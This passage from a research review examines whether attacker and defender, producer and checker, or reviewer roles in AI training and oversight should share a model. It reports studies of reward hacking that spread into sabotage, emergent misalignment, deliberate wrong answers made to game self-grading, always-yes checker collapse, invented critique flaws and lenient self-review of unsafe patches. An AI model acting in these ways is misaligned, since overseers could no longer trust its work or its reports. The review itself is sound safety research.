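Wen and colleagues cite conflicting gradients as a reason for using two models and report better defense than earlier methods without a loss of helpfulness. But their attacker received 8,800 extra examples that Self-RedTeam's did not, so the comparison can't show how much the separation contributed. It does show a practical benefit of separation, because if the roles shared weights, those examples would train the future defender to write attacks.

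TriPlay-RL (2026) adds an evaluator that learns alongside the attacker and defender, which La Malfa and colleagues describe as a way to stabilize training. Separation is more important when the evaluator learns, because if it shared weights with the defender, training the defender could change how the evaluator scores it. Safety Self-Play, the shared-weight system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), keeps a record of earlier failures and trains on them again. This may partly protect the defender if the attacker weakens, since training can still include attacks that once worked but that the attacker no longer produces.

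### Whether learning to attack makes a model unsafe

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which introduces AdvGame, gives another reason for using two models, one that does not depend on gradients. It argues that a model able to generate harmful attacks with the right prompt will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. This is partly a matter of definition. If writing an attack for a stranger counts as a harmful response, a model that does so on request is already unsafe.

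By that standard, though, many ordinary models are unsafe before any attack training. Self-play can start only because the base model already writes some attacks when prompted, and a defender trained separately from the same base may keep that ability. A direct test would be to give the attacker's instructions to a trained shared-weight defender and a trained separate one, then compare their outputs.

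Self-RedTeam provides evidence against the more worrying possibility that learning to attack makes a model less safe when nobody has asked for an attack, at least for refusing harmful requests. All five of Liu and colleagues' models had lower HarmBench rates after training in both roles. The altered Llama model, which began with almost no tendency to refuse, had the most striking drop, from 65.4% to 22.1%. But its compliance with harmless prompts that resemble attacks also fell, from 99% to 81%.

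These models were learning to defend at the same time, which may have hidden some harm from the attack training. The tests also focus on responses to harmful and harmless requests, so a model could do well on them and still have become less honest or more willing to sabotage a task.

Other research gives grounds for concern about such changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this spread from narrow harmful training to broad bad behavior "emergent misalignment". A 2026 version of the study in *Nature* reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

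In one control experiment especially relevant to attackers, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. Training on these examples did not produce the broad misalignment. The code was identical, so the difference must come from the context, which implied that the assistant was deceiving the user in the original examples but doing what the user had asked in the control.

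Inoculation prompting applies the same idea deliberately. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes it at deployment. Because the instruction already makes the behavior likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it acts without the instruction. In a harmless 2025 demonstration, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. After training, the model answered in English when it was not given the instruction, but wrote in capitals. In another 2025 paper, Nevan Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction tends to work better if it strongly draws out the unwanted behavior before training.

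The method has also worked in reinforcement learning, which is closer to self-play. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat to get a high score. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Changing one line of the training prompt to make cheating acceptable reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

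A shared-weight attacker already trains under something like an inoculation prompt. Liu and colleagues tell the attacker that it is helping developers test other models, and the defender never sees those instructions. This may be one reason learning to attack did not make their defenders less safe. They did not test this explanation, and a prompt that failed to explain the purpose of the attacks might have a different effect. Training a model to imitate thousands of attacks, as MAGIC does with its attacker, might also affect the model's behavior in other roles more than training it with rewards, as Self-RedTeam does.

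Inoculation limits where a behavior appears without removing it. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present, and its broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger. An attacker's role prompt could work the same way, so that the model is safe by default but attacks for anyone who supplies the right instructions. A developer with separate adapters can leave the attacker's adapter out of the released product, but in a shared-weight model the effects of attack training stay in the weights that serve every user.

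## Training experiments in which one model produces answers and checks them

Attack and defense are opposed by design, but producing an answer and checking it can draw on the same knowledge. A model that knows how to add fractions can use that knowledge to solve a problem and to notice when a solution adds them wrongly. Checking can also be easier. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If both points hold for a task, training one model to produce and check answers might improve its performance in both roles.

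Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one, though. To find the flaw in a plausible proof, a checker may need to understand the problem as well as someone solving it. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observe that a model often misses errors in its own solutions but can locate them by comparing its work with a correct solution. They train a checker that doesn't see the correct solution to imitate the feedback it would give if it did. On hard math problems, this roughly doubled the accuracy of a model that repeatedly revised its answers using the checker's feedback.

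### Whether practice at one job improves the other

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on math problems in two ways. Answer training rewards the model for reaching the known answer. In check training, the model still writes answers, which a program labels right or wrong, but the model is rewarded only for judging them correctly. Half of the answers it judges are wrong, so it can't score well by always giving the same verdict.

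The table shows average accuracy on six math tests, and how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model size | Answers, after answer training | Answers, after check training | Checks, before training | Checks, after answer training | Checks, after check training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
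| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the model to check answers, without rewarding it for answering well, improved its answers about as much as training it to answer did. One plausible reason is that checking a math answer often involves solving the problem again. After being trained to check, the 7B model also used about a quarter as much text to solve problems.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to check answers helps it produce them, but that answer training does little for checking. This fits the results for the two smaller models but not the largest, which gained 4.4 points in checking from answer training, almost as much as the 5.0 it gained from check training.

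They also tried training one model for both jobs. Compared with training on answering alone, rewarding both jobs within each training step changed answer accuracy by +0.9, 0 and −1.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Alternating between phases of answering and checking raised it by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. Alternating resembles sequential switching in firms, and the results suggest that one model can learn two roles more easily if it trains on them at different times. But the differences are small, and the accuracy figures are averages that give a 30-problem contest the same weight as a 500-problem test.

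Training a model to check answers also takes extra computation, which could account for some of the gain. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this more closely by allowing eight model outputs per programming problem. One model used all eight to practice writing solutions, while another wrote four solutions and made four comparisons between pairs of solutions. Replacing half of the writing practice with checking practice made this 4B model's first attempts more accurate on all three coding tests, by 2.7 to 8.7 points.

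A model that checks answers well may still be unable to produce them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognize routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. It told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but it never produced a correct route, even for networks it had trained on.

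The model judged each route by how much training had raised or lowered its chance of writing that route. Suppose training doubles the chance of writing each correct route, from one in a billion to two in a billion, and slightly lowers the chance of writing each wrong one. The model then ranks every correct route above every wrong one but still almost never writes a correct route. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen in general.

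### A proof checker that becomes the prover

A program can compare a final answer with a key, but it can't judge an ordinary written proof that way. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore first trained a model to check proofs. Mathematicians graded sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the checker's reward was 1 minus the gap between its grade and theirs.

Under this reward, a checker that gave a bad proof the right grade earned full marks even if the flaws it listed didn't exist. Shao and colleagues used expert ratings of critiques to train a meta-verifier, which rates the checker's critiques. They then multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct grade supported by invented flaws could earn nothing. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the same meta-verifier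 used in training, so the real improvement may be smaller.

The checker works much like a finder, and the meta-verifier like a confirmer. To label new proofs automatically, the researchers ran several critiques of each proof and accepted a critique that reported flaws only if most of several meta-reviews confirmed it. Running more critiques catches more flaws, and the meta-reviews help keep out false reports. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. The researchers also trained the checker to do meta-verification, so one set of weights does both jobs.

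In each round, the prover starts as a copy of the trained checker. While the prover learns to write proofs, the checker remains a separate model that grades them. The researchers then fine-tune one model on selected outputs to combine both skills, and the next round's checker starts from that model.

The prover also learns to grade its own proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. They based 76% of the reward on the proof's grade and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives up to 0.24 if the prover grades it 0, and nothing if the prover grades it 1.

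In the most demanding tests, the final prover wrote 64 proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times itself, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One model can evidently both write and check proofs well, but this one learned to check its own work from a separate checker. The experiments don't compare it with a prover that relies on a separate checker throughout.

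### When a wrong answer pays

In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. They found that summing the rewards for the answer and the self-grade made the answers worse. The model learned to give plainly wrong answers and grade them low.

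Suppose a model can earn up to 1 for its answer and up to 1 for its self-grade. On a hard question, a serious attempt is right 20% of the time and earns an average of 0.6 for its self-grade, for a total of 0.8. A plainly wrong answer with a self-grade of 0 scores higher, because it earns nothing for the answer but can earn 1 for the grade. With equal weights, a serious attempt scores higher only if it is right more than 40% of the time. DeepSeekMath-V2 gives the answer a weight of 76% and the self-grade 24%, which lowers that threshold to about 13%. This makes deliberate failure less attractive but does not rule it out.

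Qiu and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping the rewards separate. Their method, ADPO, samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. For grading, a right answer earns a reward equal to the share of wrong answers with a lower self-grade, and a wrong answer earns a reward equal to the share of right answers with a higher one. The table applies this to four invented answers. Its last three columns show how far each reward is from the group's average, leaving out a final rescaling step.

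| Answer | Self-grade | Answer reward | Grading reward | Sum | Answer only | Grading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong but plausible | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Wrong but plausible | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Plainly wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | +0.42 | −0.25 | +0.67 |

If training uses the sum, the response with the plainly wrong answer scores 0.42 above average, so training makes the whole response more likely. ADPO instead compares answers with answers and grades with grades, then uses token masks to limit which words each result can affect. The −0.25 applies only to the words of the answer and the +0.67 only to the self-grade, so training discourages the bad answer while still encouraging the low grade.

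On phone-operation tasks, this separation raised the success rate by 2.8 points when the model graded its own eight attempts and chose among them. The masks stop one job from receiving credit for the other, which Qiu and colleagues describe as isolating the two gradients. However, both updates change the same weights, so the jobs can still interfere with each other.

Separate rewards may not always be enough. Singh and colleagues reward solutions only for passing tests and comparisons only for accuracy, yet they describe a similar failure, the "Empty Solution Loop". If the checker trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the shared model may start writing empty programs because they are easy to recognize as wrong. They prevent this by training the checker only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

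### A checker on the producer's frozen weights

A checker can also use what the producer has learned without changing the producer. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DiVR, a system whose checker is an adapter plus a small scoring network on top of the producer's frozen weights. These parts are about 1% of the model's size. The producer is a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in blanks across a whole draft instead of strictly from left to right.

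In a Sudoku experiment, a simple classifier that read the producer's internal states ranked a wrong digit as more suspicious than a right one 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the producer's own confidence. Those states might therefore be useful for checking its answers, because they contained information about its errors that its confidence did not fully reveal.

To train the checker for math, Oh and colleagues sampled four solutions to each of 2,000 problems and labeled each one by whether its final answer was right. When the producer later writes a solution, the checker scores it after each block of 32 tokens. If the score is low, the producer writes four alternatives to the block, and the system keeps the version with the highest score.

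On a test of school math problems, the researchers kept this procedure fixed and changed only the source of the score. The compute figures include the checking and are relative to the compute needed to write each solution once.

| Source of the score | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 1.0× |
| The producer, prompted to judge its work | 67.9% | 3.6× |
| The producer's confidence | 72.2% | 2.5× |
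| Scoring network without an adapter | 74.2% | 3.1× |
| Scoring network with an adapter | 78.8% | 2.1× |

Asking the producer to judge its own work took extra computation without improving the results, but a small amount of training for the checking role helped considerably. The adapter accounted for 4.6 points of the gain, so the producer's knowledge was more useful once the checker could adjust how it processed the text. Learning to check could not make the producer's answers worse because the producer's weights never changed.

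However, unlike Chen and colleagues' models, the producer in this arrangement can't learn from practice at checking. The comparison also doesn't include a full-sized checker with its own weights, so it doesn't show how much the shared frozen base limits the checker.

### Shared and separate checkers compared

As with attackers and defenders, a strict test would keep total computation equal and change only whether the two roles share weights. The closest comparison here is in *Soft-SVeRL*, where Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. A checker with no answer key goes through a list of the requirements, and its verdicts determine the reward.

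When the producer and checker share weights, the model can increase its reward either by writing better answers or by approving more answers. Without safeguards, the reward rose while actual performance, measured by a program that applied exact rules, fell. The researchers call this failure "always-yes collapse".

| Checker during training | Training steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
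| Shared weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Shared weights, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Separate, more capable 20B model | 200 | 82.4% |

The frozen copy could not become more lenient, so it avoided the collapse, but the producer learned nothing useful from it. The shared checker with safeguards did better, but unlike the copy, it trained on examples with known labels, took eight votes on each requirement instead of one, and was penalized for approving parts of failed answers. A separate copy with the same training might have done as well or better. The 20B checker helped most, which suggests that a checker's skill can matter more than whether it shares the producer's weights.

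A separate checker did better by a smaller margin in Wu and Raghunathan's training experiment. They trained 8B models to improve their answers using feedback, then tested them over 20 rounds of checking and revision. A model trained without feedback reached 30.4%, one that learned from its own feedback reached 39.4%, and one that learned from a separate, frozen checker reached 43.3%. Self-checking therefore provided about 70% of the gain achieved with the separate checker. The separate checker had also learned from correct solutions, which could explain the remaining 30%.

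Qiu and colleagues report the opposite ranking. When choosing among eight answers to visual math problems, their shared model scored 65.0%, while a system with a separate judge scored 60.8%. The shared model also took less than half as long. But the separate judge had been trained only to answer questions, not to grade answers. The shared model's grading skill on this test also seemed specific to its own answers. When it chose among the other system's answers, accuracy was 60.5%, no better than with the separate judge. On the other two kinds of task, the shared model was somewhat better than the separate judge at choosing among another model's answers.

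The checker can also come from another model family. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) finds that rewards from a frozen Gemma model train better producers than rewards based on a producer's own confidence. The paper argues that a checker from the producer's own family can only favor answers to which the producer already assigns high probability. But confidence is a weak form of self-checking, as it was in DiVR, so the result is weak evidence about a trained checker that shares the producer's base model.

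### Known answers and real oversight

Most of these experiments use tasks with known answers, such as math problems with an answer key and programs with tests. In oversight, a working exploit can similarly show that a flagged flaw is real, but the flags that a confirmer rejects are much harder to label. A team could plant flaws in clean code and train the confirmer on those, but the confirmer might then learn to recognize planted flaws better than natural ones.

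The rewards also conflict less than in attacker and defender training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the producer earns a reward for a right answer whatever the checker decides, so it gains nothing by misleading the checker. The results therefore apply best to a finder and confirmer that conflict only over the threshold. They give some reason to expect that training one model in both roles would help it in each.

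If the finder is rewarded for every flag the confirmer accepts, the setup resembles Dash and colleagues' system. If the two share weights, the acceptance rate could rise because the confirmer became more lenient, even if the flags did not improve. Using a separate, frozen confirmer prevents this, but the finder can still learn to exploit the confirmer's fixed mistakes. Checking a sample of accepted flags by running the code would reveal both problems.

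## Review experiments: same conversation, fresh session or different model

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so what a model does in one role can no longer damage its performance in the other. An operator who sets roles by prompt alone must still choose whether the second role continues the same conversation, starts in a fresh session or runs on another model. Song published an experiment comparing all three in October 2026.

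### Ten ways to review the same work

Song's scheme has four kinds of independence: context (from the original conversation), temporal (from earlier reviews), structural (from the author's authority) and model. Model independence means that the reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean for review: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function, for a total of 150. Reviewers examined every piece three times under each of ten conditions, for 900 sessions, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

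The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A reviewer with 60% precision and 20% recall has an F1 of 30%, below the ordinary average of 40%, so a reviewer who does well on only one of the two gets a low score. The table gives averages over sessions.

| Reviewer | What it sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | Everything | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
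| Claude, second pass in that conversation | Everything, plus its first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, fresh session as a sub-agent | Work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work and original request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
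| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work and original request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and original request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

The fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than the same conversation, but the difference was not significant. The two conditions also differed in whether Claude could see the original request. Only the second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session. It did worse, even though Claude had instructions to look for what it had missed. GPT-5.4 scored highest, though not significantly above the fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, gave no advantage over Claude.

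F1 weights precision and recall equally, which a team choosing a finder would not. GPT-5.4 found 40% of the errors when it saw only the work, compared with 27% for Claude in a fresh session, and its precision was only four points lower. On code, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1 (40.7%), while on tutorials every outside reviewer scored higher than every Claude condition. Outside reviewers raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge, such as claiming that a tool Claude had used does not exist.

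### Pairing two reviews

An organization that can run two reviews may care more about how many errors they find together. In the first run of each condition, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Of these, 35 were the same, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%), and the difference is statistically significant.

But GPT-5.4 had found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews together. So Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair because its members were different, or because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer of this material. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised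 the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Song also discloses serious problems with the data. The 360 Claude sessions have no raw output, only files that the session running the experiment wrote afterwards. For one of the three same-conversation runs, 92% of the descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not be genuine model output. Song excluded that run and 14 failed calls to outside models. With all sessions included, the same-conversation score drops to 24.5% and the fresh session's lead grows from 1.5 points to 4.1, so the main comparison depends heavily on one doubtful run.

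Results also varied a lot between runs. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2% in the first run and 23.7% in the third. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The 56.7% figure comes from the first run.

The automatic matching adds uncertainty. It can credit a finding that points to the right line but describes the wrong problem, and it counts a real flaw that nobody planted as a false alarm. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English, while the matcher looked for Korean keywords, which may have lowered Claude's score. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it ran in. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions an answer file, but Song cannot rule out that the model had access to one.

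### When reviewers miss the same errors

Two reviewers who each find 30% of errors will together find 51% if their misses are independent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), but only 30% if they miss the same errors. In Song's first run, Claude and GPT-5.4 would together have found about 64% of the errors if their misses had been independent. They found 56.7%, which suggests that their misses overlapped more than chance would predict.

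Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this. If two checkers err on shares p₁ and p₂ of the cases, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share on which both err is:

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. For the two invented reviewers, a drop of that size would raise the share of errors that at least one of them finds from 43.4% to 45.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the second reviewer with one that finds 40% of errors would raise that share to 49.9%.

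The measured benefit of mixing model families was just as small. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate one.

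*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 60% agreement on wrong answers that Song cites. The figure is from HELM, a leaderboard whose questions had three wrong options, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. After accounting for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models made more similar errors even when they came from different developers, so changing suppliers may help less as models improve.

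Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option can mislead any model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Voting discards correct answers that only a minority of models give. A finder that keeps every model's flags would preserve correct minority flags, but a confirmer would then have many more flags to check.

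Panels of confirmers have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judge models. By the standard formula for n equally correlated votes, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), the nine judges are worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

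### Checking work from another model family

Experiments that measure how much a checker improves results are more favorable to mixing models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Each checker saw only a problem and an answer, and decided whether to accept the answer. They measured the gain as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in their family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

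Strong reasoning models may gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their work as they write. Phrases that suggest self-checking, such as "let me check", appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

Part of the advantage of checking other models could be arithmetic. If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and half of the original answers are right, 82% of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of 32 points. If 90% of the original answers are right, the same checker raises the figure only to about 98%, a gain of eight points. A strong model checking its own work therefore has less room for improvement than one checking weaker models. Weak models' errors are also easier to spot, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification*, a study of 15 models on mathematics,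 knowledge and reasoning problems.

A more capable checker does not always help either. Zhou and colleagues describe cases, particularly with strong generators, where GPT-4o improved results no more than a 7-billion-parameter model did. Choosing the most capable confirmer is therefore not a safe substitute for testing it on the finder's actual flags.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Even an imperfect second model can help decide which answers to examine first. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have a second model read the first model's answer and calculate the probability it assigns to each word. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't generate any text.

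They score the method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. This advantage makes sense for confident errors, because the first model's uncertainty is low when it makes them. But on some retrieval questions, the first model's uncertainty was as good or better. The models had at most 8 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

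Disagreement between a finder and a confirmer is a reason to run a test or ask a person. Their agreement is weaker evidence, because two models that make the same error will also agree.

### Models judging their own work

When a model approves its own bad work, it may not know enough to see the problem, or it may judge more leniently because the work is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility by keeping the work fixed and changing where it appeared. Ten models rated code patches and computer actions either in a new context, where the user presented the work, or in the conversation where they had just produced it.

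On patches that software tests could mark as right or wrong, the model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the user asked for a rating as a follow-up question, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Rating in the same conversation raised the ratings most for incorrect patches. In another setting, where instructions hidden in the code had led the model to write an unsafe patch, it was up to five times as likely to approve that patch in the same conversation as in a new one.

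Telling a model in a new context that it had written the patch made little difference, and extra reasoning did not reliably help. The bias also mostly disappeared when researchers inserted another model's code into the conversation as if the rating model had written it. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work.

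This could explain why Song found so little benefit from a fresh session. Song planted the errors in separate sessions, so Claude was not reviewing mistakes it had just made. Khullar and colleagues test the more realistic case for a coding agent that approves its own changes. Their result is a good reason to start a new context, but not to buy another model, because the same model did well once the work came from the user.

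Self-preference is a related bias, in which a judge chooses its own answer over another model's. Researchers may have overstated it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and added a matched control group, because a judge that is unsure about a hard question will often choose wrongly no matter who wrote the answers. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, but not knowing the right answer often better explains why a judge prefers its own wrong one, and a fresh session cannot fix that lack of knowledge.

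### What to show the confirmer

A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but the operator can bring back some of its influence by passing on the finder's conclusions. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different surrounding text. The main set had 435 vulnerable pieces of C or C++ and 435 safe counterparts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable code and 32 points more of the safe code when told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when told it had marked the code safe. GPT-5.2 flagged about ten points less of both. The reported verdict did not help either model tell vulnerable code from safe code.

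Reassurance can be even more damaging. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on finding signs of poor design in code. Both reported almost nothing when the prompt claimed that the code had already passed an automated inspection. Llama 3.1 went from finding half of the overlong methods to finding almost none.

These results support Anthropic's advice to keep the finder's reasoning from the confirmer, and they suggest withholding the finder's verdict and confidence too. The request to check the code would still hint that someone suspects a problem, but an operator could weaken that hint by mixing in some code that nobody has flagged. Requiring the confirmer to identify the flaw itself would also help, because Shahriar and colleagues found that models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without naming the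 actual vulnerability.

It is less clear whether a reviewer should see background facts. In Song's experiment, hiding the original request raised F1 by two to three points for both Gemini models and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged, but these differences may be chance. A reviewer without the request has to judge the work by its content alone, which may help it notice a contradiction. A security confirmer may still need facts such as which inputs a program trusts, and the operator can provide these without the finder's conclusions.

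### What a role prompt changes

Shahriar and colleagues also compared two prompts that differed almost only in the role they gave the model. One asked it to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines, and the other asked it to identify potential violations. Asking for violations raised recall in all eight models, by an average of 19.6 points on the C and C++ code. It also raised the share of safe code they flagged, by an average of 18.3 points, and precision barely changed.

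The prompt moved the threshold, as did the guidelines that Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewers, but it did not improve the models' judgment. These models could barely tell vulnerable code from safe code to begin with. In a related test on the same code, their precision was only 49% to 55%, and flagging at random would give 50% because half of the code was vulnerable. The required answer format also limited explanations to ten words. A model that can investigate a codebase and run programs might respond to a role prompt by searching differently.

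Small additions to a prompt can matter as much as the role. Recall fell by an average of 25 points, compared with a neutral prompt, when the prompt said that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms. It barely changed when the prompt warned that missed vulnerabilities could cause a breach. An operator who warns a confirmer about the harm from false alarms should therefore check how many real flaws it starts to reject.

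Role prompts may also change which problems a model reports. In a small case study, Song had three models audit two C libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. About 23% of the findings from two audits appeared in both when one model took two different roles, compared with about 15% when two models took the same role. Changing the model therefore changed the findings more than changing the role did. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, so the additional ones may be false alarms.

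### One agent or several with the same computation

A second role requires at least one more model call, and extra computation can improve results however the operator divides the work. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of systems in which several agents communicate. The agents had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those advantages disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers, usually combined by a vote.

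One set of results in the audit, from Choi and colleagues (2025), separates the effect of debate from the effect of collecting several answers. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised that to 71.5%. But a simple vote on the five agents' first answers, without any debate, was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation than the debate.

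Debates use many tokens because agents have to read each other's answers. If five agents answer twice, and each reads the other four agents' first answers before the second round, they write ten answers and read 20. If an answer is as long as the prompt, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, debate did not beat a vote that used the same number of tokens.

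*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a single agent matched or beat several agents on questions that require several linked steps, given the same budget of reasoning tokens. The paper's theory predicts that several agents become competitive when one agent cannot make good use of everything in its context. This may happen in a large codebase, where a finder's long search record could distract it when it judges one flag.

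These tests mostly use questions with one right answer, so they are only indirect evidence about code review, where two reviewers can find different flaws. Song's comparison of pairs is closer to code review, but it matches the number of reviews and not the tokens they used.

The theory in *PACE* also helps explain when a confirmer can do more than repeat the search. If all the agents start with the same information, discussion cannot add any, although it can prompt them to think longer. A confirmer that only rereads the finder's code therefore gains no new information, but one that runs a test, as in Agarwal's OpenSSL case, does, even if both roles use the same model.

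## How deployed systems divide the roles

Companies that already use models for oversight had to choose how to divide the roles before anyone had shown which arrangement works best. Their choices range from one model that both writes and reviews code to a separate attacker model that its developer never releases. Most of the evidence comes from these companies, which sell the systems or depend on them.

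| System | Roles | What the roles share | What is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex code review | Writing code, reviewing it | The underlying model | The task and the training for it |
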